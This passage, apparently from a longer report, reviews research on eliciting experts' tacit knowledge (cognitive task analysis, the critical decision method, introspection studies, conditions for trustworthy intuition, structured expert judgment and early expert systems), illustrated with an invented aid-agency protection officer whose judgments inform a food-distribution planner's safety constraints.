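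Recovering the missing steps also seems worthwhile. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the list from the interviews. On a model of the neck, the group taught from the list scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the group taught the ordinary way. However, the scoring checklist came from the same interviews, and the two groups had different instructors. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

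### Whether people can report their own reasons

Experts may also give a wrong reason when they don't know the real one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reversed Polanyi's phrase, arguing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

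Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked what caused a judgment often look for a plausible cause, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting any memory of making the judgment. Their answer will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a file about a job applicant, rate her, and say how much various details had influenced them. The researchers varied five details between readers, such as the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee, so they could measure the real effects. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for likeability and close to zero for sympathy and flexibility. Other people, who hadn't seen a file and guessed how such details would affect someone, gave nearly the same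 answers as the readers and were about as accurate.

If this applies to experts, it's a problem for anyone writing constraints. Suppose the protection officer rejects a site because the market beside the road has fallen quiet. When asked why, she says the site is near a barracks, which is what protection officers are supposed to worry about. The engineer then writes a rule about barracks, and the planner accepts the next site with a quiet market. Nisbett and Bellows's comparison suggests asking people who never saw the site to guess why she rejected it. If their guesses match her answer, she may still be right, but her answer isn't evidence that she had special insight into her own judgment.

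Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their subjects may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports.

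Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a model of when people's reports of their own thinking can be trusted. People can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud while working, or translating an image into words, changes their thinking little. When asked about something they did not pay attention to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong. People often infer in this way when asked for motives or general explanations. Asking drivers to call out every hazard they see gives them the extra task of continually checking their thoughts for hazards, so a protection officer who did this might look at the road differently from usual.

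Ericsson and Simon argued that researchers in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed mostly asked the wrong questions, often too late. Some questions invited people to speculate. Others were about differences between experimental groups, which nobody could remember because each person had been in only one group. This seems true of the stocking study, where the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that the researchers in that study asked people about the causes of their decision process and not about the process itself.

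When the questions are better, reports can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards is much simpler than judging a road. Ericsson and Simon also admitted they could only speculate about what people had attended to in the studies they criticized.

Newer evidence favours the more optimistic side, at least for everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. The participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two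 studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for good guesses, so shared theories alone can't explain the result. But the participants were given the nine attributes and only had to weigh them, whereas a protection officer on an unfamiliar road first has to pick out what matters.

The psychologist Adam Morris has also suggested that people fail to report some mental steps only because they weren't paying attention to them. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), he compares these steps to the person in a gorilla suit whom viewers of an experimental film miss while busy with another task. If he is right, an officer who prepared to watch her own reactions on her next site visit might be able to report things that now seem automatic. Morris says the direct evidence for this idea is still very limited.

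Despite their disagreement, Nisbett and Wilson's list of what people can report overlaps heavily with Ericsson and Simon's. It includes what people were attending to, what they felt, what they planned and what intermediate conclusions they reached. An engineer who asks the officer why she generally avoids barracks is asking for a theory. It would be safer to ask her, soon after she visits and rejects a site, what she noticed first and what she did next. Ericsson and Simon also repeat the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such an account is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. If the officer describes a road without mentioning danger, the engineer can't conclude that the road is safe.

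## Cognitive task analysis step by step

An interviewer doing a cognitive task analysis mostly asks an expert about one occasion and what the expert noticed and did, and seldom asks for general rules. The answers are close to what Ericsson and Simon thought people could report well. The best-established version is the critical decision method (CDM), which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published in 1989 and adapted from an older technique for collecting accounts of critical incidents.

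Cognitive task analysis belongs to a line of research called naturalistic decision making. Militello (2026) writes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that this research grew out of dissatisfaction with laboratory studies, which mostly gave students tidy problems. Klein and others wanted to know how experienced people decide under time pressure, with vague goals and incomplete information. Militello joined Klein's company in 1991 and has developed these methods ever since, so she knows them well but isn't a neutral judge of them.

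An interviewer should start by reading whatever the field has written down. Hoffman's manual *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005) points out that asking a terrain expert what limestone is would waste the expert's time. For the invented food planner, the engineer would read the Sphere handbook first. But documents leave things out, sometimes because an organization could hardly print them. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch.

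### One incident, told several times

A CDM interview takes up to two hours and goes over the same incident repeatedly. The protection officer's interview below and the planner are both invented.

The interviewer first asks for a real incident in which experience mattered and a newcomer might well have acted differently. Militello says that new interviewers can find this step particularly hard. The engineer asks the officer for a time when she changed a distribution plan even though nothing in the reports called for it. The officer also needs an incident she can discuss without exposing anyone, so she picks one in which nobody was hurt.

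She then tells the story once with few interruptions. Two days before a distribution at a school, she says, she drove out to look at the road, didn't like it, and got the distribution moved. So far the engineer has learned almost nothing that a planner could use.

Next they build a timeline. The interviewer writes down the events in order, reads them back and asks for corrections. Together they mark the decision points, where the expert's understanding of the situation changed or she could have done something else. Militello warns that interviewers who rush past the timeline can end up with a jumbled account. In the engineer's first draft, the officer reaches the checkpoint at 8:40 and telephones the leader of the women's committee ten minutes later. When the officer hears this read back, she says she made the call at 8:25, before she got to the checkpoint, so something had worried her before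 she saw any soldiers.

Next, the interviewer asks the deepening questions at each point on the timeline. Hoffman's form for a shorter version of the method includes questions about what information the person used, where it came from, how the case compared with typical ones, and whether the person consulted any official guidance and trusted it. Interviewers also ask what the person was trying to achieve and what she expected to happen next. The officer remembers that it was a market day and that she expected to pass five or six women selling tea at a bend in the road, but nobody was there. The committee leader told her on the phone that women had begun walking that stretch only in groups. At the checkpoint, a soldier asked her driver which day the trucks were coming.

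Finally, the interviewer changes details of the story and asks "what if". If the tea sellers had been at the bend, the officer says, she would have driven on and taken the soldier's question as small talk. If the committee leader had told her that the sellers were all at a funeral, she would probably have kept the site. The engineer also asks what a new colleague would have missed. The officer thinks a newcomer would have counted the soldiers, found the same four as last month and reported no change.

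The engineer puts the answers into a table:

| Cue | What the officer took it to mean | What she did | What a newcomer might have thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tea sellers at the bend on a market day | People who use this road have heard of trouble | Telephoned the women's committee | A slow morning |
| Women walk this stretch only in groups | The trouble is here and concerns women | Began thinking about other sites | A sensible precaution |
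| A soldier asks when the trucks are coming | Soldiers may stop people carrying food home | Asked the food team to move the distribution | Small talk |

The "what if" answers show what would have changed the decision, which is what the surgeons in the teaching studies most often left out. They also help the engineer avoid a bad rule, such as rejecting every site without tea sellers, which would exclude the site where they had gone to a funeral. The officer made a phone call about the missing tea sellers, and a system could ask a person to do the same. No database records tea sellers, though, so somebody still has to drive down the road to check whether they are there.

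People's accounts of an incident may change over the months after it. Militello cites a 1987 study in which people described their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. This eases the worry about forgetting, but people can also repeat a mistaken account consistently.

### ACTA and thinking aloud

CDM takes practice, and in the 1990s the US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could learn quickly. The result was applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA). *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) sets it out as three interviews, any of which an interviewer can use alone.

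- In the *task diagram*, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that need difficult thinking. This takes about 20 minutes and shows where to spend the rest of the time.
- In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer asks for short examples of particular kinds of skill, such as spotting that something is amiss or improvising. One of Hoffman's questions is whether the data ever pointed one way while the expert's own judgment pointed another.
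- In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be a page of text. The interviewer then goes through the main events and asks how the expert read the situation, which cues mattered and what mistakes a less experienced person might make.

The interviewer collects the results in a *cognitive demands table*, much like the one above. Militello and colleagues accept that the short examples from a knowledge audit lack the detail of a full CDM account and don't convey how events unfolded as a full account does.

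The simulation interview would suit the food agency well, because the planner produces scenarios all day. The engineer could show the officer a proposed site and ask her to approve or reject it. She wouldn't have to remember an incident, and several officers could judge the same plan. But an expert can respond only to what the scenario includes. A map of the school and the road has no tea sellers on it, so she wouldn't notice they were missing.

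Militello and her colleagues evaluated ACTA by giving a six-hour workshop to psychology graduate students who were new to the method. Twelve students then interviewed firefighters, and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Psychologists and experts in the two fields rated the material and concluded that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about how the experts thought. Beginners can evidently gather useful information with ACTA. But the ratings covered only what the students had written down, so they are little evidence of what the firefighters and technicians left out.

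In the *think-aloud* method, an expert does the task and says whatever comes to mind while doing it. This leaves the expert little time to forget or invent a reason, but talking takes attention away from the work. A 2019 review by neonatal researchers in Edmonton, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, advises against using the method while a team is reviving a real baby, since it could make care worse. It suggests using a simulation, or showing staff a recording afterwards to prompt their memory. In some studies the staff wore glasses that tracked their gaze, so the recording also showed where they had been looking.

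A protection officer has another reason not to think aloud on the job, because talking into a recorder as she passes a checkpoint is likely to attract the soldiers' attention. She could think aloud afterwards at her desk, while watching a video of the road if it was safe to make one.

### What the nurses knew

Some of the best evidence that these interviews recover unwritten knowledge comes from nurses who look after premature babies. In their work, as in the officer's, the first signs of a disaster are faint and usually turn out to mean nothing.

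Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used CDM to ask experienced neonatal nurses how they recognized early sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. According to the Edmonton review, 36% of the cues the nurses had used to diagnose it correctly appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. These included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Training materials and nursing textbooks later included the new cues. Militello reports that a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific.

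Other nurses recognized the cues, so the first group probably didn't invent them. But this doesn't show how well the cues predict sepsis. If nurses describe only babies who turned out to be ill, the interviewer won't hear about the babies who looked tired but were fine. An engineer who collected only the officer's successes would have the same problem and might build a planner that rejected far too many sites.

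*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) partly fixed this. It dealt with necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. The disease killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it, and its early signs look much like those of an immature digestive system. Militello's team interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each. Fourteen were experts whom their managers had nominated, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care. The other five averaged two years. Each nurse first described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a false alarm and for a case she had missed or mistaken for something else.

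The team split the incidents at each point where a nurse's view of the baby changed, which gave 117 segments. Two people independently coded 24 of these. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for how worried the nurse was, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. So the cues in such a table may be more reliable than the actions, although an engineer writing constraints needs both.

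The textbooks already listed the common signs of the disease. What they mostly failed to do was separate early signs from late ones or explain how to combine them. A growing belly came up in 29% of the segments in which nurses were least worried, in 45% and 44% of those at the next two levels, and in 19% of those at the highest, so by itself it says little about how sick a baby is. From the interviews, Militello drew up three rules:

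1. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing belly or undigested milk in the stomach, make an experienced nurse look for more.
2. Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually make her call a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the baby's feeds.
3. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that the baby needs attention immediately.

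If designers of safety constraints gave the planner a flat list of warning signs, it would either reject nearly every road or wait for the equivalent of a hard abdomen. Most of the nurses' knowledge was about which signs belong together and how strongly to react at each stage. The officer's table has the same pattern, with a phone call for the first cue and a new site only after the third.

Militello didn't test the rules on new patients, so the study can't show how many cases they would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. She was also surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the strategies. If so, an agency may not need to wait until its most senior officer, usually the hardest to book, has two hours free.

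Experts and novices did differ in a later project on sepsis in children. *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition* (Patterson, Militello and colleagues, 2016) reports that the experts described testing hypotheses more often, and described more moments when a patient did not develop as they had expected. Likewise, the officer noticed the missing tea sellers only because she expected to see them. These are good reasons to keep the question about expectations even when an interview is running late.

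### Better training and incomplete lists

Most attempts to measure the value of CTA have focused on training. In one comparison described on LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* page, a surgeon taught new doctors to insert a catheter into a large vein. One group heard a lecture based on a CTA of two experts, and the other heard the surgeon's own explanation.

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined many such studies in a meta-analysis. The Edmonton review gives their overall effect as a Hedges's *g* of 0.871, which is large for research on teaching. Hedges's *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner taught from a CTA would do better than about 81% of learners taught in some other way. Militello also says that training built on the sepsis interviews with Patterson improved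 both recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes, which is more persuasive evidence than a test score.

This is only indirect evidence that the interviews produced a complete account. Suppose a job involves 100 dangers, a teacher's normal lecture covers 30 and a CTA raises this to 60. Students who hear about 60 should do considerably better, but comparing the two classes would not reveal the 40 that are still missing. The students will learn some of those 40 later, from colleagues and from frightening experiences on the ward, but a planner whose constraints came from the same list will keep choosing sites without accounting for any of them unless somebody updates its constraints.

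The published studies also focus on routine events, which are the wrong kind for this purpose. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions in real settings. CDM was the most common method, and 36 studies used it alone. Sixty-four studies dealt with routine events, 13 with challenging ones, and only three with rare events or anomalies. An interview that begins with a remembered incident is a poor way to learn about something the expert has never encountered. Premortems and hazard studies approach that problem differently.

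Protection work also differs somewhat from surgery. Simons and Richards (2023) list social services and child welfare among the fields that use CTA, and these are probably more similar to protection work. The list shows that people in those fields find the method worth using, which is weaker than evidence that it works.

### How many experts to ask

Cognitive task analysis needs more than one expert. In the study of emergency airway surgery, even a prompted expert left out about a third of the steps on the combined list. If each expert independently had a two-thirds chance of mentioning any given step, *n* experts would on average cover 1 − (1/3)^*n* of the steps. That is 89% for two experts, 96% for three and nearly 99% for four.

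These figures are too optimistic because they assume that experts forget independently, when people who trained together tend to leave out the same things. In Swaby and colleagues' review, only one of the 80 studies set out to determine how many experts a standard account of a procedure needs. A simpler check is for an agency to keep interviewing until new people stop adding cues, and then interview someone with a different job. The Edmonton reviewers expect doctors, nurses and midwives to give quite different accounts of the same resuscitation, and an expert at a major hospital may know little about working in a poor one. The officer's driver sees the road more often than she does, and the women who carry food along it know things about it that neither the officer nor the driver can know.

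Experts also disagree about the same case. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023) put 102 anesthesiologists through four realistic simulated emergencies, including a patient with dangerously low blood pressure after an operation and another who became agitated on waking. Weinger, Anders and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive interviews* that people without clinical training interviewed each anesthesiologist for 40 minutes after every emergency. The doctors received no feedback until the end of the day, so comments on the first case could not influence their account of the second.

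A preliminary analysis of 64 transcripts showed that the interviews had captured the different challenges of the four emergencies, and that anesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case in different ways. When every expert describes a different remembered incident, an engineer can't easily tell whether two officers disagree or have worked on different roads. Giving several officers the same proposed site would make disagreements visible. The study needed standard questions and special training for interviewers, who also had to overcome social norms that interfered with the interviews. An engineer may have similar trouble if they are too polite to ask an experienced officer the same question a third time.

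Once the experts' accounts have been collected, someone has to decide how to handle the differences between them. A project on sepsis training for nursing students, *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), used CDM interviews to supply the decisions for realistic scenarios. It then used a Delphi study, which asks a panel for its views in several rounds, to seek agreement on what the course should include. The food agency could do the same, but a panel that votes on the officer's cues might drop the tea sellers from the list because only one person has ever noticed them.

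### Where a language model could help

The main resource CTA requires is people's time. In 1997, Militello, Hutton and their co-workers were already asking whether software could do parts of it, and whether an expert could perform it on herself.

A language model is well suited to some of this work. The deepening questions come from a list, and a model can ask them at every point on a timeline, where a human interviewer might skip some out of fatigue or embarrassment. It can also sort transcripts into cues, meanings and actions. To check the sorting, the agency could have a trained person code a sample of the same interviews, calculate kappa between the person's codes and the model's, and compare the results with the nursing study. Agreement of about 0.8 on cues would match what two human coders achieved there. The human coders reached only 0.50 on actions, so matching them would mean less,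 and the agency would do better to write clearer coding instructions first.

Checking a model's interviewing is harder because the transcript doesn't show which questions the model should have asked but didn't. The anesthesiology study suggests a fair test. Human interviewers and the model would question comparable officers about the same proposed sites, and other officers would judge the resulting cues without knowing whether a person or the model had done the interview. The number of useful cues would matter more than how much the interviewed officers enjoyed the conversation.

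Such a test should check especially for leading questions. If a model asks the officer whether a nearby barracks bothered her, she may give the barracks as her reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests, and never mention the tea sellers. A fluent summary written after the interview can also introduce a reason she never gave. The engineer can guard against this by requiring each row of the table to cite the officer's own words, and by having her read the finished table.

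The officer may also be less willing to talk to a model. She can ask a colleague to stop taking notes, but a model needs a record of what she says, and if an outside company runs the model, that record leaves the agency. This may be acceptable for the incident with the tea sellers, but for an assault that only two women know about, she should probably tell a person instead or leave the reason out.

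## When what experts say is wrong, partial or out of date

An interview can record an expert's reasoning accurately and still produce a false rule. In the invented example, the protection officer took the missing tea sellers as a sign of trouble and had the distribution moved. Nobody was hurt at the new site, but perhaps nobody would have been hurt at the school either. Before writing the officer's cues into the food planner, the engineer needs a way to judge whether the officer's experience could have taught her what those cues mean.

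### When intuition deserves trust

The best-known answer comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein, who helped create the critical decision method, had spent much of his career studying good intuition in people such as fire commanders. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments that exposed bad intuition. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions:

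1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between things a person could identify and what happens next.
2. The person has had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their bets. Long-term political forecasting lacks that regularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

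The same person can meet the conditions for expertise in one part of a job but not another, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A few of the cues neonatal nurses use to recognize sepsis are the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor with years of experience on adult wards might confidently misread them. The protection officer may be excellent at judging whether a road looks normal today but poor at predicting whether fighting will reach it in three months.

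### What twenty quiet distributions can teach

Rare harms give people little to learn from. Suppose 500 people walk to each distribution, and one journey in 10,000 on this road ends in an assault. After 20 distributions people have made 10,000 journeys, and the chance that no assault has happened is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. On a road half as dangerous, the chance is 61%. If the officer hears of only one assault in five, the chance that she has heard of none rises to 82% on the first road and 90% on the second, so she can barely tell the two roads apart from experience. This calculation assumes that assaults are independent, but real attacks cluster, as they did around Bentiu, which makes a record with no assaults even less informative.

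When she rejects a site, nobody walks there, so she gets no feedback on whether she was right. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked out. A warning about a road could come true in a similar way. If the agency stops using the road, fewer people travel on it, and an emptier road may be more dangerous.

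An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each one, even after statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. An officer who hears the same rumour from three colleagues will feel surer than if she had heard it once, even though all three may have heard it from the same driver.

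The officer learns every week whether her predictions about queues and late trucks were right, but her feedback on assaults is what Kahneman and Klein call "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Her confidence may therefore be least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm, whether she believes a road is safe or fears that it isn't. An engineer would be wrong to ask her to rate her certainty from one to ten and then use the ratings as weights in the planner.

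Klein's experts give some grounds for optimism, since people who get clear feedback, such as engineers, often know where their competence ends. Recognizing that a situation is abnormal is also a separate skill from predicting what will happen next. The officer had driven past the bend on dozens of market days, so she had plenty of chances to learn what was normal there, but few to learn what precedes an assault. She therefore had better grounds for saying "something has changed here, so call someone" than "there will be an attack on Thursday", which supports her decision to phone after the first cue.

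Replacing her with a statistical formula would be difficult. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas predicted better than people in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. But a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. Assaults at checkpoints offer almost none of these.

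A formula that imitates the expert could still help. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same standards every time. The agency could fit a formula to the officer's verdicts on many sites and ask her to look again whenever her verdict differs from the formula's, although the formula would reproduce her mistakes.

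### Stories, near misses and causes

Experts also learn from events they didn't witness. Over years of thinking and talking about the work, fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways for organizations to do the same, which are to study the few events they have in more detail or to work through events that nearly happened or might have. It also warns that neither way guarantees valid knowledge.

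*Ambulance nurses' experiences as the sole caregiver with critical patients*, an interview study of nurses who work alone on long ambulance journeys, shows how much people depend on colleagues for help with rare events. The nurses named critically ill children and blocked airways as examples, and said that experience with such cases took a long time to build up. For newcomers, colleagues were the most valuable resource for reducing stress. But the interviews were about how the nurses felt, and a colleague's advice can reduce stress even when it is wrong.

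Near misses are more common than disasters, so they offer more chances to learn. In hospitals, where a near miss is an error that never reaches the patient, these events can reveal weaknesses without harming patients, but staff find them harder to learn from than actual harm, according to *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*. One reason, according to Dillon and Tinsley (2008) in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, is that managers tend to count a near miss as a success and then feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) add in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people become more careful if they see the event as a disaster that almost happened, but take more risk if they see it as one that didn't happen.

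Suppose soldiers stop four women carrying food and let them go after an argument. If the food team records "all recipients passed the checkpoint", the record will make the road look safer. The engineer should ask the officer what prevented a worse outcome. If the answer is that a commander happened to drive by, the engineer should count the event as a warning.

Another defence of expert knowledge is that people can understand how a harm happens without knowing how often. The officer may not know whether the assault rate is one in 5,000 journeys or one in 50,000. But she has often seen that soldiers demand food when their pay is late, that slow queues send women home after dark, and that nobody lives along the last kilometre. She gets regular feedback on each of these, even if she has never seen them combine into an assault. A constraint that distributions must close early enough for women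 to walk home in daylight can rest on this knowledge without an estimate of frequency.

A coherent causal story inspires confidence whether or not it is true. The engineer can reduce this risk by checking each link separately, for example by asking the driver whether the soldiers demand more when their pay is late. The engineer also can't rank sites by causes alone, because an experienced officer can think of a way for someone to get hurt at almost any of them.

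### Weighting experts by their record

Ranking two imperfect sites takes at least a rough estimate of how likely each harm is. *Structured expert judgment* is a family of formal procedures for getting such estimates from people. Roger Cooke's version, the *classical model*, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers the *target questions*, for which adequate data don't exist, and a set of *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later. Experts usually give three numbers for each: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it.
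2. The analyst scores each expert's *statistical accuracy*. An accurate expert should find that about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers fall into the four intervals that the three numbers create. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the observed ones, the gap is *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). For *N* questions, the score is the probability that an accurate expert would show a gap at least this large by chance, which the analyst finds by comparing 2*N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
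3. The analyst scores *information*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without this, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges.
4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst combines the others' answers in a weighted average.

Overconfidence severely lowers an expert's accuracy score. If an expert's 90% ranges were sound, the probability that seven or more of ten true answers would fall outside them would be about nine in a million.

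Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions, using 33 professional studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. In an average panel, the best expert's accuracy score was about 890,000 times the worst's, so an agency's choice of experts matters a great deal. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this test was generous because it used the same questions that set the weights. They then set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies.

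The performance-weighted answers had that advantage because they were narrower. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. An agency might reasonably prefer the wider range from equal weighting for a rare and serious harm, where false precision is a large part of the danger. Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers gave conflicting results.

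Even the harder test used calibration questions, because researchers rarely get to observe the target quantities. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on the classical model, also notes that people turn to experts when data are missing, so they have little to check the experts against. The agency could ask protection officers to estimate how many people came to last month's distribution or how long the walk home took. But someone could answer those questions well and know nothing about assaults, as fractionated expertise would predict. Questions about past assaults would be closer to the target, but the "true" answers would be counts of reported assaults, so the scores would favour experts who were good at predicting reports. The agency could sensibly use Cooke's method for attendance and walking times, but using it for assaults would make a poorly founded number look rigorous.

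### Whose knowledge gets recorded

Cooke's scoring also favours people who are used to thinking in percentages, which the women who carry the food home may never have needed to do. These women can be excluded even earlier, when an agency decides who counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in Klein's tradition usually find experts by asking their peers, much as managers nominated the expert nurses in Militello's study. The staff in the agency's office are unlikely to nominate a woman who collects food there.

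The two conditions for trusting intuition apply to her as much as to the officer. The table shows how they apply to four people in the invented example.

| Person | What experience can teach them | What they are badly placed to judge | Why it may go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who walks the road every week | Which stretches, hours and soldiers are dangerous | A road she has never used | Nobody asks her, or she fears reprisals |
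| The agency's driver | How behaviour at the checkpoint changes from day to day | What happens to people on foot after he has left | He may get the blame for having used the road |
| The protection officer | Which patterns recur across many sites | What people hide from the agency | She may not want to contradict her manager |
| An international specialist | How similar dangers developed in other countries | Whether a local joke is a threat | Seldom a problem, since people write down what specialists say |

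People's interests also affect what they say. Families who live near the school may call its road safe because they want the food close by, and the food team may agree because the site is cheap. Meetings can make this worse because a driver is unlikely to correct a more senior director. Kahneman and Klein describe how organizations gradually suppress doubts once they commit to a major plan. The engineer can interview people separately, talk to the driver before the director has announced a preference, and promise that nobody will be disciplined for reporting a near miss.

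Interviewers also filter what experts tell them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing people who built *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. She found that the builders systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it. Their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the builders' phrase for failing abruptly outside a narrow area. The builders considered this a technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their selective way of collecting knowledge and their unspoken assumptions also contributed.

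Asking the people affected doesn't fully solve this. Researchers building a system to explain migraine to patients observed clinics and interviewed both sufferers and physicians. The system's knowledge base covered medical terms, triggers, symptoms, treatments and side effects. Forsythe still later criticized its hidden cultural assumptions, and the Ferguson Report, a newsletter on health information, urged developers of systems for patients to read the critique. Similarly, an engineer may interview 50 women and have nowhere to write "we don't go there any more" because the form has boxes for the date, place and perpetrator of each incident.

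The form should therefore have room for remarks that fit no category, and the agency should record which groups it hasn't asked. When accounts conflict, averaging them is usually a mistake. If the officer calls a road safe and the women avoid it, they may know about different hours of the day, and the effort of sending someone to find out is small compared with the harm of an assault.

### Lessons from the first expert systems

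Even a true and complete set of rules goes out of date, as the builders of expert systems discovered in the 1970s and 1980s. DENDRAL, one of the earliest, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Its first version had facts such as the atomic weight of carbon written into the program itself, so adding an element meant changing the code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on building such systems, says it was already obvious from DENDRAL that putting specialist knowledge into a program was a bottleneck. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, gave the problem its usual name, the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. "Knowledge engineers", often graduate students, sat with a specialist and slowly turned complicated judgments into simple rules.

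The rules worked well until a case required something that nobody had thought to include. MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, could respond to cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines by recommending two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996) remarked that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) identified this brittleness and the amount of labour as the major limits on large programs, and set out to overcome both by giving a computer common sense.

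Even successful systems took a lot of work to maintain. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC began rewriting it in a new language.

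Gill (1995), in *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, telephoned to trace commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were still thriving. Systems were abandoned mainly because users didn't accept them, developers left, priorities shifted, and companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, rather than because of technical or economic failure. An aid agency whose staff change every year or two should expect the same problems.

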